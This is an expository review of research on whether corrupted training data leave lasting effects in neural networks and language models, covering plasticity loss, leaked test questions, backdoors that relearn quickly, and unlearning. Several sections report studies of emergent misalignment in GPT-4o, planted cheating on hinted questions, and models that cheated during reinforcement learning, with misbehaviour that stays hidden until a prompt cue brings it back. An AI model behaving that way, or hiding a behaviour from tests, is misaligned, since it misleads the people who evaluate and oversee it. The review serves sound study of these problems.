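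A rate that is constant on paper can also become lower in effect. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, explain why. Many networks contain normalization layers, which rescale the signals passing through them. In the simplest case, doubling all the weights leaves the output unchanged. The gradient, however, becomes half as large while the weights are twice as large, so each step changes the weights by only a quarter as much in relative terms. For ordinary gradient descent the effective learning rate is therefore

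$$\tilde{\eta} = \frac{\eta}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}$$

where $\lVert\theta\rVert$ is the overall size of the weights. For methods such as Adam, which largely ignore the size of the gradient, it is $\eta/\lVert\theta\rVert$. If the weights grow over years of training, a continual learner can gradually lose the ability to correct old mistakes even though nobody has lowered its learning rate.

Pawlak's reset repaired the damage, but without it the same networks did not recover in 160 epochs on the ordinary schedule.

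If a training program already raised its learning rate at regular intervals, nobody would have to notice a fault. Lyle and colleagues tested such a schedule on networks that had clean but limited early data. It restored their accuracy even when the increases did not coincide with new data arriving, as long as the program also kept the weights from growing. But in some Atari games, agents that kept cycling back to a high learning rate became unstable, and they did better when the cycling stopped after an initial period.

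The reset also worked less well when only some classes had been corrupted. After Pawlak blurred the early images of one, two or five of the ten classes, the networks tended to confuse those classes with the others, but did not confuse the classes that had always been clean with each other. Overall accuracy could stay high, which made the damage harder to notice. Raising the learning rate also changes the whole network, including the parts that were working. These limits are significant because a real fault is likely to affect only some kinds of data.

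The type of distortion also mattered. At a moderate strength, changes to brightness or colour saturation left no measurable gap. Fog, frost and ordinary blur left gaps of less than two percentage points on the standard schedule, while coarse pixels, heavy image compression and a glass-like distortion left larger ones.

### Clean data can do similar damage

Even correct early data can cause this kind of harm. Warm-starting means continuing to train an existing network when more data arrive, instead of restarting from random weights. *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2019) split a clean dataset in two and trained networks on the first part, then on all of it. These networks were less accurate on new images than networks trained on all the data from the start.

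Logistic regression, a simple model with a convex loss, showed no significant damage. The word-weight spam filter is the same kind of model, so the theory that predicts it will recover also predicts it will tolerate a narrow start.

Pawlak treated warm-starting as a form of corruption and compared it with image distortion in the same setup. Early training on 1,000 clean images, 2% of the dataset, did more lasting harm than the distorted images did. A learning-rate reset removed this gap. *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025) reports that shrinking the weights and adding random noise, or resetting the last layer, sometimes gave a warm-started network higher accuracy than training from scratch.

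A new spam filter has little mail to learn from in its first weeks, so it would have a poor start even with correct labels. If the provider's filter learns less well than one trained from scratch on all the mail, part of the difference may come from the small amount of early mail rather than the false labels.

Very long training on clean data can also reduce a network's plasticity. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this on long sequences of image-classification tasks, using many networks and training methods. Penalizing large weights helped considerably, and continually giving new random weights to a small fraction of little-used units appeared to preserve plasticity indefinitely.

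Loss of plasticity is a separate problem from forgetting, and Lyle and colleagues distinguish two forms of it. In the first, a network can no longer fit new training data. In the second, it fits the data but does poorly on examples it has not seen. A spam filter with the second form might correctly classify every reported example of a new fraud and still miss most variations of it.

The newest evidence comes from language models. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) studied models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting the tables that represent individual tokens. They trained the models on eight languages in turn, 5 billion tokens at a time, for up to 48 cycles. After each cycle, they measured how quickly a copy of the model learned a ninth language, Vietnamese. They then discarded the copy,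 so the main model was never trained on Vietnamese.

At first, training on other languages helped most of the models learn Vietnamese, but eventually every model began to learn it more slowly. The 5-million-parameter model started to decline after the first cycle and the 83-million-parameter model after the seventh. The effect was fairly small, but it appeared even with a fresh optimizer state and a new learning-rate warm-up for each language. Restarting the learning rate therefore does not prevent every kind of plasticity loss.

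Abrupt changes of language were not the cause either, since the three smallest models also lost plasticity on a constant mixture of all eight. From the results, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues estimated that the decline begins after $T$ blocks of 5 billion tokens, where

$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5}\, P^{\,0.8269}$$

and $P$ is the number of parameters. For a model with a billion parameters this gives about 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. That is well beyond the range they tested, but it roughly agrees with earlier work by Springer and colleagues, who found that one-billion-parameter models became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of pretraining.

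The researchers also looked for a cause inside the models. They found growing weights, units with little activity, and attention heads (the parts that select which earlier words to use) that focused on almost everything or on very little. None of these changes matched the decline in every model.

A filter that learns new frauds slowly after several years might therefore have slowed down even without the bad week. To attribute the slowdown to the corruption, a researcher needs to compare the filter with a model that has trained for just as long on clean data. Pawlak's blur experiment included such a model. The upside-down images served a similar purpose in the original study, because networks trained on them for just as long still recovered.

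### One corrupted task in a sequence

The blur experiments had only two phases. Pawlak and colleagues came closer to continual learning by corrupting one task in a sequence. They used two methods that limit forgetting without stored examples. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) trains the network to keep its outputs for old classes close to what they were before the new task. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for old tasks, as measured by Fisher information.

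In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the researchers blurred one or both of the two classes in the third of five tasks. The table shows the change in final accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same method trained on clean data. Training on all classes together is the control.

| Training method | Classes blurred in third task | Earlier tasks | Later tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All classes together | Both | +0.7 | +0.7 |
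| All classes together | One | +0.4 | +0.3 |
| LwF | Both | −3.2 | +1.5 |
| LwF | One | −18.5 | −13.7 |
| EWC | Both | +3.4 | +5.5 |
| EWC | One | −7.9 | +0.9 |

Blurring one class did more harm than blurring both, although it corrupted half as many images. With one class blurred, the network can tell the two classes apart by the blur alone, so it does not have to learn what the objects look like. Pawlak and colleagues suspect that relying on this shortcut interferes with later learning. The spam filter would face the same problem if a logging fault removed the links from every message labelled spam and no others.

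The evidence for harm to later tasks comes mainly from LwF. With EWC, later tasks did about as well as they did without corruption, or slightly better. But EWC had little accuracy to lose, since even without corruption it averaged only 18.2% across the ten classes, where guessing would give 10%.

Results on CIFAR-100 were similar. Blurring half the classes in the fourth of six tasks lowered LwF's scores by 7.1 points on earlier tasks and 7.4 on later ones, but lowered EWC's by only 0.4 on later tasks. On Tiny ImageNet, which has slightly larger images, LwF's scores fell by 5.5 and 3.9 points, respectively.

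Some of these losses do not reflect reduced plasticity. At test time, the network had to pick from all the classes it had seen. After an attack that blurred one class of a pair, it almost never predicted that class and predicted the other far too often. A network can therefore fail on a later task by assigning images to an old class, even if it has learned useful features for the new ones.

Corrupting the first task did the most damage. A network that began on partly blurred images had trouble learning useful patterns in later tasks, which fits the idea of a critical period. Pawlak and colleagues consider this less of a practical threat because developers usually have the most control over the first data a model trains on. Developers have less of that control when a service starts learning from its users on launch day.

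The strength of the protection against forgetting also changed how the damage was split between later and earlier tasks. With a weak LwF penalty, the corrupted task lowered accuracy by 12.6 points on later tasks and 3.1 on earlier ones. With a penalty ten times as strong, the losses were 7.4 and 7.1 points. A stronger penalty limits how far the bad task can change the network. It also preserves more accuracy on old tasks, so they may have had more to lose.

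The attack worked only when the corruption was heavy. Corrupting 80% of the images in half the task's classes was much less effective than corrupting all of them, and the mildest blur barely affected other tasks. When the network could also train on 2,000 stored examples, the harm to other tasks disappeared, but the corrupted task remained badly damaged. The stored examples from other tasks were all clean, which a developer could not normally guarantee.

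The images in these experiments were at most 64 pixels wide, and only two tasks followed the corrupted one in the main tests. The results show that a single bad task can still affect learning two tasks later, but demonstrating permanent damage would require a much longer sequence of tasks. Pawlak and colleagues propose detecting the bad task and rolling back instead of waiting for recovery.

### Weaker evidence in language models

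If early training limited language models as firmly as blur limited the image networks, long training on one language should make a second harder to learn. *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues, 2024) tested this with GPT-2 and RoBERTa, each with about 130 million parameters. Some models learned German or Finnish first and then English. Others learned both languages together, with the same amount of text in each.

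The late learners ended up as good at English as the others, or better, but they quickly forgot their first language. Extending the training from 6 passes through each language to 48 did not produce a critical period. A critical period appeared only when the researchers deliberately reduced plasticity by adding EWC before English began. The models then kept more of their first language and learned English much less well.

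Harwani and Zheng seem to have found the opposite. They trained models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters on English, code, mathematics, German or Finnish for the first half of training, then trained all of them on a mixture that was three-quarters English. At every size, the models that started on something else ended up worse at English than those that started on English.

Harwani and Zheng's English-first models had read more than twice as much English by the end, so part of their advantage may come from the extra English. They report that each phase was long enough for learning to level off, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out. In Constantinescu and colleagues' study, models trained only on English also beat the late learners, again after reading twice as much English. When the amount of English was held equal, starting late did no harm.

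Neither study directly tests recovery from a bad start, because German and computer code are not corrupted data. *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models* (2025) comes closer. In that study, a model with 1.3 billion parameters was trained on unfiltered web text for 150,000 or 200,000 steps, then on filtered text for another 50,000. It improved about as much as models that had used filtered text from the beginning. Unfiltered web text is only mildly bad, though, and a model can still learn ordinary language from most of it. It is more like the small brightness changes that left no gap in Pawlak's image networks than like the heavy blur that left one.

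## The case that the corruption disappears from view but stays in the model

Training barely changes a model that already gets its data right, so whatever produced an old behaviour can stay in the weights after the behaviour has gone. On the third view, this is why some corruption later returns.

A network with two weights is enough to show the effect. Suppose a unit inside the spam filter responds to the code "KX-41" with strength $a$, and the filter multiplies that response by $b$ before subtracting it from the message's spam score. The code then lowers the score by $ab$. Let the loss be $\tfrac{1}{2}(ab - y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 in the bad week and 0 afterwards, when messages with the code arrive correctly labelled. The updates are

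$$a \leftarrow a - \eta\,(ab - y)\,b \qquad\quad b \leftarrow b - \eta\,(ab - y)\,a$$

Suppose the bad week leaves $a = 2$ and $b = 0.5$, so $ab = 1$. Correct labels then shrink both weights, but the updates to $a$ are proportional to $b$ and fade as $b$ nears zero. With small steps, $a^2 - b^2$ stays almost constant, so $b$ reaches zero while $a$ is still about 1.94. The code then no longer affects the score, so even a test that includes it shows no problem. Training on more correctly labeled mail changes neither weight.

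If the spammers start again, $ab$ grows at a rate proportional to $a^2 + b^2$. That sum is 3.75 in the repaired filter and 0.02 in a clean-history filter whose weights are both still 0.1. So although the repaired filter's behaviour has recovered, it starts relearning the backdoor almost 200 times as fast.

In a real network, training on other inputs may also change $a$, so only experiments can show how often the source of a behaviour survives.

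### Leaked test questions

In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) used leaked test questions as the corruption. A model trained on a test's questions and answers gets a score that overstates its ability. This fault is milder than a backdoor, but it is easy to measure.

The researchers took four pretrained language models, two from Qwen2.5 and two from Gemma 3, with between 500 million and 4 billion parameters. They trained two versions of each on another 25 billion tokens of web text, code and mathematics. For the contaminated version, they scattered five copies of the test questions from GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MBPP (short programming tasks) through the first 2 billion tokens. The clean version had no test questions. After the contaminated portion, the contaminated models trained on about 23 billion clean tokens.

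Scores for the contaminated version of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model jumped when it was exposed to the leaked questions, more sharply in programming than in mathematics, and then fell back to the clean version's level. By the end of this phase, none of the models had a consistent advantage from the leak.

The researchers then gave both versions further training on the separate practice questions that come with each test. They fine-tuned some copies on worked solutions and trained others with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each question and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. None of this data contained test questions, but the contaminated version regained its advantage. It led by more than 2 percentage points in every reported case except one, the smallest Qwen model after fine-tuning on mathematics. The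 largest gaps were about 4 points.

Fine-tuning on mathematics problems raises a model's mathematics score even if its history is clean, so a rise in the contaminated model's score would not have revealed the leak by itself. The leak shows only in how many more points the contaminated model gained than the clean-history one.

However, the gaps are small for the size of the tests. The confidence intervals reflect the limited number of questions. If a model answers a share $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, its score has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. If two models each answer about half of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions correctly, the 95% interval for the difference extends roughly 3.8 points either way, so a 2-point gap in one model could be chance. This calculation probably overstates the uncertainty from the limited number of questions, because it treats the two scores as independent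 even though both models answer the same questions.

However, the intervals don't account for variation between training runs. Two clean models trained with different random seeds would also score somewhat differently, which could explain some of each gap. The main evidence is that the gaps go in the same direction across models. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the fine-tuned and GRPO models of each size came from the same pair of pretraining runs. Repeating the pretraining runs with new seeds would make the result much firmer.

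What survived also went beyond memorization. Kocyigit and Yildirim tested the models on GSMPlus, which contains altered versions of the GSM8K questions, and on a separate programming test. After ordinary fine-tuning, the contaminated models had an extra advantage only on the leaked tests. After GRPO, they also did somewhat better on the tests that had not leaked, so they had apparently learned something useful from the leak, perhaps including the format of the questions.

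Two features of the experiment made the leak's effect more likely to survive. The learning rate was low throughout, at a level typical of the end of pretraining, and low rates slow the removal of old errors. The later fine-tuning also covered the same kind of problem as the leak. For the spam filter, the closest parallel would be later training on a related task, such as detecting fraud, which might bring back an effect of the bad week that training on ordinary mail had hidden.

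### Misbehaviour that depends on the prompt

Sometimes changing the prompt is enough to reveal the corruption. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which training a language model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely. For example, when researchers fine-tune OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user, it also starts to give dangerous medical advice and praise Nazis.

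Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 ordinary conversations in which the assistant behaved well. They asked the resulting models eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and repeated each question 100 times. After 10,000 good conversations, the models gave almost no misaligned answers and did about as well as the original GPT-4o on a test of truthfulness.

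The researchers then instructed the model to put its answer into a code template, as a Python string, a format that resembled the insecure-code training. The share of misaligned answers rose to 0.41%, ten times the rate without the instruction. Most of the misaligned answers came from two of the eight questions. The original GPT-4o gave none under the same instruction.

The same pattern appeared in GPT-4.1, with a second set of good conversations, and in DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model that the researchers trained on up to 43,000 conversations. Other hints of programming, such as a note that the user was a Python programmer, also raised the rate.

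A rate of 0.41% is about one answer in 240, so the good conversations had removed most of the hidden misbehaviour as well as the visible kind. For comparison, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 25.0% of the time under the same instruction when it was fine-tuned on a mix of 90% insecure code and 10% good conversations. This experiment therefore partly supports the first view.

Mixing good and bad training data hid much more of the misalignment. When only 20% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 22.3% of questions with the coding instruction, but to less than 0.4% without it. In another experiment, a model was trained on recipes, of which one in five was for a fish dish with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model answered normally when a user was bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user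 was bored on a fishing trip.

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning teaches both a general tendency to misbehave and a tendency tied to features of the training context. Training on good conversations counteracts the general tendency but has less effect on the one tied to code, because those conversations contain few coding templates. Similarly, clean mail without "KX-41" left the filter's weight for "KX-41" unchanged. A continual learner often receives bad data mixed with good, as the spam filter did if only some of its second-week labels were wrong, and the mixture could teach it when to misbehave. However, the models in the mixing experiments had no further good training after the mixed data, so their rates of misbehavior do not predict what would remain after years of clean mail.

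The comparison with the original GPT-4o also doesn't quite rule out the possibility that training on any code, even secure code, changes the answers a model gives in a code template. A closer clean-history model would have learned from secure code first and then from the same conversations. Still, code training alone is an unlikely explanation, because in a related experiment GPT-4.1 models fine-tuned on secure code had misalignment rates near zero when the prompts resembled the training data.

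The effect may be larger when safety training covers only some of a model's uses. Dubiński and colleagues cite work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on models that had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. After safety training on chat prompts, the models no longer showed misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which they acted as agents.

### Does suppression survive more training?

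In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) planted two kinds of misbehaviour in language models, suppressed them, and then kept training the models. The first was cheating on multiple-choice questions, where the model picked a wrong option if the prompt hinted at it, for example by claiming that an MIT researcher had chosen option E. The second was emergent misalignment, which came from training on 6,000 examples of insecure code and had no particular cue in the prompt.

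Most of the experiments used GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The researchers compared several ways of suppressing the behaviour:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trained the model to imitate good answers. For the cheating model, these were 1,000 correct solutions to questions with misleading hints.
- GRPO rewarded the correct answer and penalised the one in the hint. For the misaligned model, a second language model scored the answers instead.
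- Gradient ascent reversed the usual update on the bad examples, raising the loss on them.
- Prefix-SFT started from part of a bad answer and trained the model to continue with a fixed correction.
- PEARL, the researchers' own method, also started from partial bad answers, but let the model write its own continuations and rewarded the good ones.

PEARL is based on the idea that a partly corrected model seldom starts a bad answer during ordinary training, so it gets little practice at recovering from one. Each method was applied after someone had noticed the behaviour, so none of these models recovered on its own. The tests that followed are still relevant, because a continually learning model keeps training after its behaviour looks normal.

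He and colleagues measured cheating as the share of questions on which a model answered correctly without a hint but gave the wrong answer the hint suggested when the hint was present. Planting the behaviour had brought this exploit rate to 70.3%. After suppressing the behaviour, they trained some copies of the model on 6,000 harmless examples of mathematical reasoning and programming, and others on 2,000 of the original cheating examples. The table gives the exploit rates for GPT-OSS-20B, in percent.

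| Suppression method | After suppression | After harmless training | After renewed cheating data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.9 | 11.1 | 35.5 |
| GRPO | 6.6 | 12.4 | 36.3 |
| PEARL | 2.0 | 4.1 | 21.8 |

Harmless training roughly doubled the exploit rates, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the planted behaviour was returning. The original GPT-OSS-20B, which nobody had taught to cheat, had an exploit rate of 26.1%. Suppression had pushed the models well below that level, and harmless training may have just moved them back towards it. Telling these explanations apart would require giving an original model the same suppression and harmless training, which the researchers did not do.

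In a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, training on harmless examples after SFT changed the exploit rate little, from 3.9% to 4.5%. GRPO had failed to suppress the exploit in this model, leaving a rate of 74.8% and much lower accuracy. Training on harmless examples after GRPO cut the rate to 5.2% and restored the accuracy.

The emergent misalignment did not return in GPT-OSS-20B after harmless training. All five suppressed models tested gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time afterwards. In the SFT model, the rate fell from 3.62% to 0.88%.

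Renewed exposure to insecure code had a much stronger effect. He and colleagues included the original model in this test, and the next table shows the percentage of misaligned answers. The GRPO and PEARL models had a short round of SFT first. The last method, fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of secure code, is the closest to replacing bad data with good.

| Model | Before renewed exposure | After 2,000 examples | After 18,000 examples |
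|---|---|---|---|
| Original, never misaligned | 1.45 | 13.31 | 26.52 |
| Suppressed by SFT | 3.83 | 7.21 | 14.82 |
| Suppressed by GRPO | 3.15 | 4.30 | 6.28 |
| Suppressed by PEARL | 1.02 | 1.15 | 1.67 |
| Suppressed by secure code | 4.58 | 11.29 | 16.84 |

If the suppressed models had kept a head start, they should have become misaligned faster than the original, but all four became misaligned more slowly. This counts against the third view, though not decisively, because the suppression training may also have made the models more resistant to bad data, which would hide a head start. The experiment lacked a comparison with an original model given the same suppression training.

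The cheating test also leaves open whether the corruption stayed in the model. The exploit rate was 35.5% after 2,000 examples, but the original model started at 26.1% and might have reached a similar rate from the same examples. Cheating that returns after renewed exposure is evidence of hidden corruption only if a model with a clean history takes longer to reach the same rate.

### Leftover content or nearby weights

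Some models quickly learn material they have never trained on. In *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026), one attack gave image classifiers up to 89% accuracy on a CIFAR-10 class that was never in their training data. *UNO* (2025) compared image generators that had "unlearned" some of their data with generators retrained without it. The unlearned generators picked up the removed material less readily than the retrained ones on handwritten digits, but more readily on faces.

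Other experiments found a clear difference from the clean-history model. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024), Min, Qin and colleagues removed backdoors from image classifiers with several standard methods. They then trained the classifiers for five passes through 1,000 images, only a few of which contained the trigger. For two of the best removal methods, the attack success rate rose by an average of about 82 and 85 percentage points, while it stayed low in classifiers that had never had the backdoor.

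In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) removed the possible objection that the repaired model's behaviour was not quite normal to begin with. They trained one small language model on English and Korean, and a clean-history model on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the clean-history model's output probabilities in both languages, until the two agreed almost perfectly. They also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to reproduce the same outputs.

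All three then trained on Korean for 500 steps. The formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the other two, which learned at about the same speed. An experiment with multiplication and division gave the same result. A model can therefore match a model with a clean history almost exactly in tests and still learn at a different speed afterward. Korean had made up half of the bilingual model's training data, though, so brief corruption might leave a much weaker trace.

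Fast relearning could have two causes. Part of the old mechanism may survive, like the weight $a$ that still responds to "KX-41". Or later training may have broken the mechanism but left the weights close enough to working values that a few steps on bad data rebuild it. The difference matters to an operator because a surviving part might become active again after harmless training or an unusual prompt, while a broken mechanism should do little harm unless similar bad data arrive again.

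One way to tell them apart is to continue training on data that contain none of the lost material. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) did this with image classifiers that had unlearned particular training examples. Fine-tuning on the remaining examples alone raised accuracy on the forgotten ones from around 50% to nearly 100%, while a model retrained without the forgotten examples stayed at 50%. The later data could not have supplied the missing labels, so some information about them must have survived in the weights. Kocyigit and Yildirim's experiment has the same logic, since their later training contained no test questions, but its effect was much smaller.

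*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that, in language models, training on sentences structured like the forgotten ones revived more of the forgotten material than training on text about the same topic. An ordinary data stream might therefore revive old corruption through text that looks unrelated to it.

Another approach is to look for the content without any training. The coding instruction in Dubiński and colleagues' experiment drew out misbehaviour that was already in the weights. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), by contrast, researchers failed to recover unlearned knowledge from a 6-billion-parameter language model using special prompts, examples in the prompt and a coarser rounding of the weights. The knowledge could have been gone, or those methods could have been unable to reach it.

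There is also good evidence that how far a repair moves a model's weights affects how easily the corruption returns. Siddiqui and colleagues found that a model resisted relearning better when its weights had moved further from the original ones. Min and colleagues found something similar for backdoors, and made them harder to revive by pushing the repaired weights further from the poisoned ones. Lee and colleagues shrank a repaired model's weights and added random noise, then retrained it to restore its outputs. The strongest version of this method produced a model as hard to corrupt again as one retrained from scratch on filtered data, using 60–80% of the compute. But moving or scrambling the weights can also destroy leftover content, so either the distance or the loss of that content could explain these results.

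A better test would control for distance from the corrupted weights. A researcher could copy a model just before the bad data arrive, train one copy with them and the other without, and then suppress the behaviour in the first copy until both are equally far from the corrupted weights. If the suppressed copy still relearned the behaviour faster, distance alone could not explain the difference. None of these experiments included that comparison. Most also used a short, deliberate repair phase, whereas a continual learner may keep changing its weights for years, which could move them much further from the corrupted values.

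## Does the order of training still matter at the end?

Suppose two copies of the spam filter train on the same good week and bad week of mail, but in opposite orders, and then on the same two years of ordinary mail. If clean training removes corruption, the two filters should end up alike, because the later training would also erase the effect of the order. If early damage is permanent, the filter that started with the bad week should stay worse. On the third view, the two could behave alike while their weights still differ.

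### Two steps in opposite orders

Order matters because each step changes the point at which the training program computes the next gradient. Take one small step on source A and then one on source B. Let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be the gradients of the two losses at the starting weights $\theta_0$. Let $H_A$ and $H_B$ be the matrices of second derivatives, which give the rate at which each gradient changes as the weights move. The step on A moves the weights by $-\eta g_A$, which changes B's gradient from $g_B$ to about $g_B - \eta H_B g_A$. After both steps, the weights are

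$$\theta_{AB} \approx \theta_0 - \eta g_A - \eta g_B + \eta^2 H_B g_A$$

In the opposite order, the last term is $\eta^2 H_A g_B$ and the rest is the same, so

$$\theta_{AB} - \theta_{BA} \approx \eta^2\,(H_B g_A - H_A g_B)$$

For example, suppose a single weight starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1. Source A pulls the weight towards 1, with loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-1)^2$, and source B pulls it towards 0, with loss $\tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2$. If A comes first, the weight goes to 0.1 and then back to 0.09. If B comes first, the weight stays at 0 and then goes to 0.10. In the formula, $g_A = -1$, $g_B = 0$ and both second derivatives are 1, which gives $0.01 \times (-1) = -0.01$, the difference between 0.09 and 0.10.

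If both versions then train on the same examples, this gap fades as it did for the earlier one-weight learner. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) explains that order makes no difference to the final solution when the loss is convex, but that with the non-convex losses of neural networks, it can determine which low-loss region the weights end up in. For example, on the loss with two minima at −1 and 1, if one order leaves the weight at −0.005 and the other at 0.005, clean training takes the first to −1 and the second to 1. The gap grows from 0.01 to 2 in fewer than 100 steps, and no amount of further clean data closes it.

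The formula is reliable only for short stretches of training. *The Geometry of Sequential Learning* (Sweeney, 2026) used it to predict which of two training orders would give a language model the lower loss on a third dataset. In instruction tuning, the prediction was right 98.1% of the time with one step per source but only 73.1% of the time with 20 steps, which is far fewer than a week of corrupted updates involves.

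It also assumes plain gradient descent. Many optimizers, including AdamW, move the weights along a running average of recent gradients, so each gradient takes effect over many steps. With a typical setting, the first gradient in a run of 16 steps has had about 82% of its full effect by the end of the run, and the last has had 10%. *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (Sweeney, 2026) shows that this makes the effect of order proportional to $\eta$ instead of $\eta^2$, and therefore much larger when $\eta$ is small. If training continues, though, much of this extra effect should disappear, because the rest of the last gradient's effect arrives over the following steps.

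Even a temporary effect can mislead a researcher who compares two models. Sweeney fine-tuned a small Llama model on two different mixtures of mathematics and code, shuffling each mixture in 25 ways. At the highest learning rate, about 44% of comparisons between one run of each mixture gave the opposite result to the overall average. The true difference between the mixtures was tiny, but some of the reported differences between contaminated models and their clean-history models are also tiny, so those comparisons need several shuffles too.

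### Reading the order from the weights

Sweeney (2026), in *Commutator Memory*, looked for the effect of training order in the weights of four language models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. Starting from the same model, Sweeney took one plain gradient step on each of two text sources, in both orders. The sources were six kinds of text, including code, news and legal documents. The formula predicts the direction in which the two resulting models should differ, so their relative positions along that direction should show which order produced each one. This test identified the order correctly in 66 of 72 cases (92%), including all 36 cases for the two larger models.

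The test needs both final models, the starting model and data from both sources. With only one of the two final models, the test did no better than chance for three of the four language models. An operator has only the final model that the service trained, so they could not use this test to find out whether that model was trained on bad data early.

Sweeney also measured how long the difference lasted. In 20 runs with a 4-billion-parameter model, both versions took 16 more steps on the same batches of a third kind of text. In 18 of the runs, the two versions initially differed in the predicted direction. The median share of that difference remaining was 27% after 4 steps, 14% after 8 and 7% after 16.

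These figures support the first view, but they cover only one direction, and two models that no longer differ in it can still differ in many others. In both runs that paired code with legal text, the difference changed sign within four steps, so later training did more than shrink it. The original disturbance was also only one step per source, much less than a week of bad labels.

### When a small difference grows

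In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) followed whole networks for much longer. They trained a network up to some point, copied it and made a small change to the copy's weights. In one version, the change imitated a single extra training step on a separate batch. They then trained the original and the copy on identical batches in the same order, so that any further difference between them could come only from that change.

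Early in training, changing a single weight was enough to send the two networks to different minima. Kwok and colleagues tested weights along the straight line between the two trained networks and found that the loss rose in the middle, which means the networks were in separate low-loss regions. Later in training, the same small change did not separate them, although a large enough change still did. Wider networks were more stable, and pretrained ones were more stable by orders of magnitude. A provider that builds its spam filter on a pretrained model therefore has less reason to worry about a bad second week than one that starts from random weights.

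So a brief early disturbance can permanently change a network even when all later data are the same. The change isn't necessarily harmful, since the networks that diverged reached similar accuracy.

Language models show a similar pattern. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten pretraining runs at each of five model sizes, up to 410 million parameters. Each run used the same documents in a different order and started from different random weights. Apart from two runs with sudden jumps in their loss, models of the same size ended with similar accuracy. However, they often gave different answers to individual questions. Their agreement was about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Because the starting weights changed along with the order, the experiment does not isolate the effect of order.

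A corrupted model that answers differently from its clean-history model may still have recovered fully, because two clean models would also disagree. To attribute the difference to corruption, a researcher has to show that it is larger than the usual difference between clean runs, or that the corrupted model does consistently worse.

Fully shuffled data may also understate the importance of order, because every part of the run then contains much the same mixture. In *What Should Data Teach?* (2026), models that received the same specially selected early data in three different orders finished with a perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, of between 7.67 and 7.70. But a model that began with specially selected data stayed ahead of one with an ordinary start throughout a run of 100 billion tokens, on every kind of text tested. The effects of a bad start might last as long.

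### Traces that training has no reason to remove

Some traces of training order last without visibly affecting accuracy. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a language model with about a billion parameters on six sets of facts about famous people, one set after another. They replaced the names with made-up ones so that the model could not answer from its earlier training. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input, to predict whether a name came from the first set or the sixth. The probe was right more than 90% of the time, even for names it had not been trained on.

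Next, they shuffled all six sets together and trained the model on the mixture for another 30 passes. Nothing in this data distinguished early names from late ones, yet a newly trained probe still classified about 63% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy fell mostly in the first few passes, then stayed roughly level. The probe did no better than chance on models trained only on the mixture, so the remaining signal must have come from the original order.

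Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that nothing in gradient descent pushes a model to remove a distinction that does not affect the loss. The weight $a$ in the two-weight spam filter persisted for the same reason. The trace may be harmless, though, because a probe can detect information that the model never uses. The study did not test whether early facts made later ones harder to learn.

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a trace closer to corruption. Researchers fine-tuned models towards a behaviour, then trained them in the opposite direction until their behaviour scores returned to the starting level. The models still gave the first-stage data a higher probability than the original model did. This probability was generally higher the longer the first stage had lasted, which suggests that at least part of the trace came from that stage. The second stage might also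 have raised the probability, for instance by making the format more familiar.

### A changed setting in preference training

Path dependence can also come from a temporary change in the training settings. A system shows hysteresis when it does not return to its earlier state after a setting returns to its earlier value, as when iron stays magnetised after someone switches off an electromagnet. In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) looked for hysteresis in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely. A setting called $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss responds to the difference between the two answers.

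Pollanen trained one version of Mistral-7B, an open language model, for 200 steps with $\beta$ at 0.01, and another for 200 steps at 0.02 followed by 200 at 0.01. Pollanen repeated both with five random seeds and measured how much more probable correct answers were than wrong ones under the model.

| Test | 0.01 throughout | 0.02, then 0.01 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | +0.29 | −0.12 | 0.032 |
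| Format | −0.76 | −1.02 | 0.021 |
| Resisting false claims | −0.75 | −1.71 | 0.109 |

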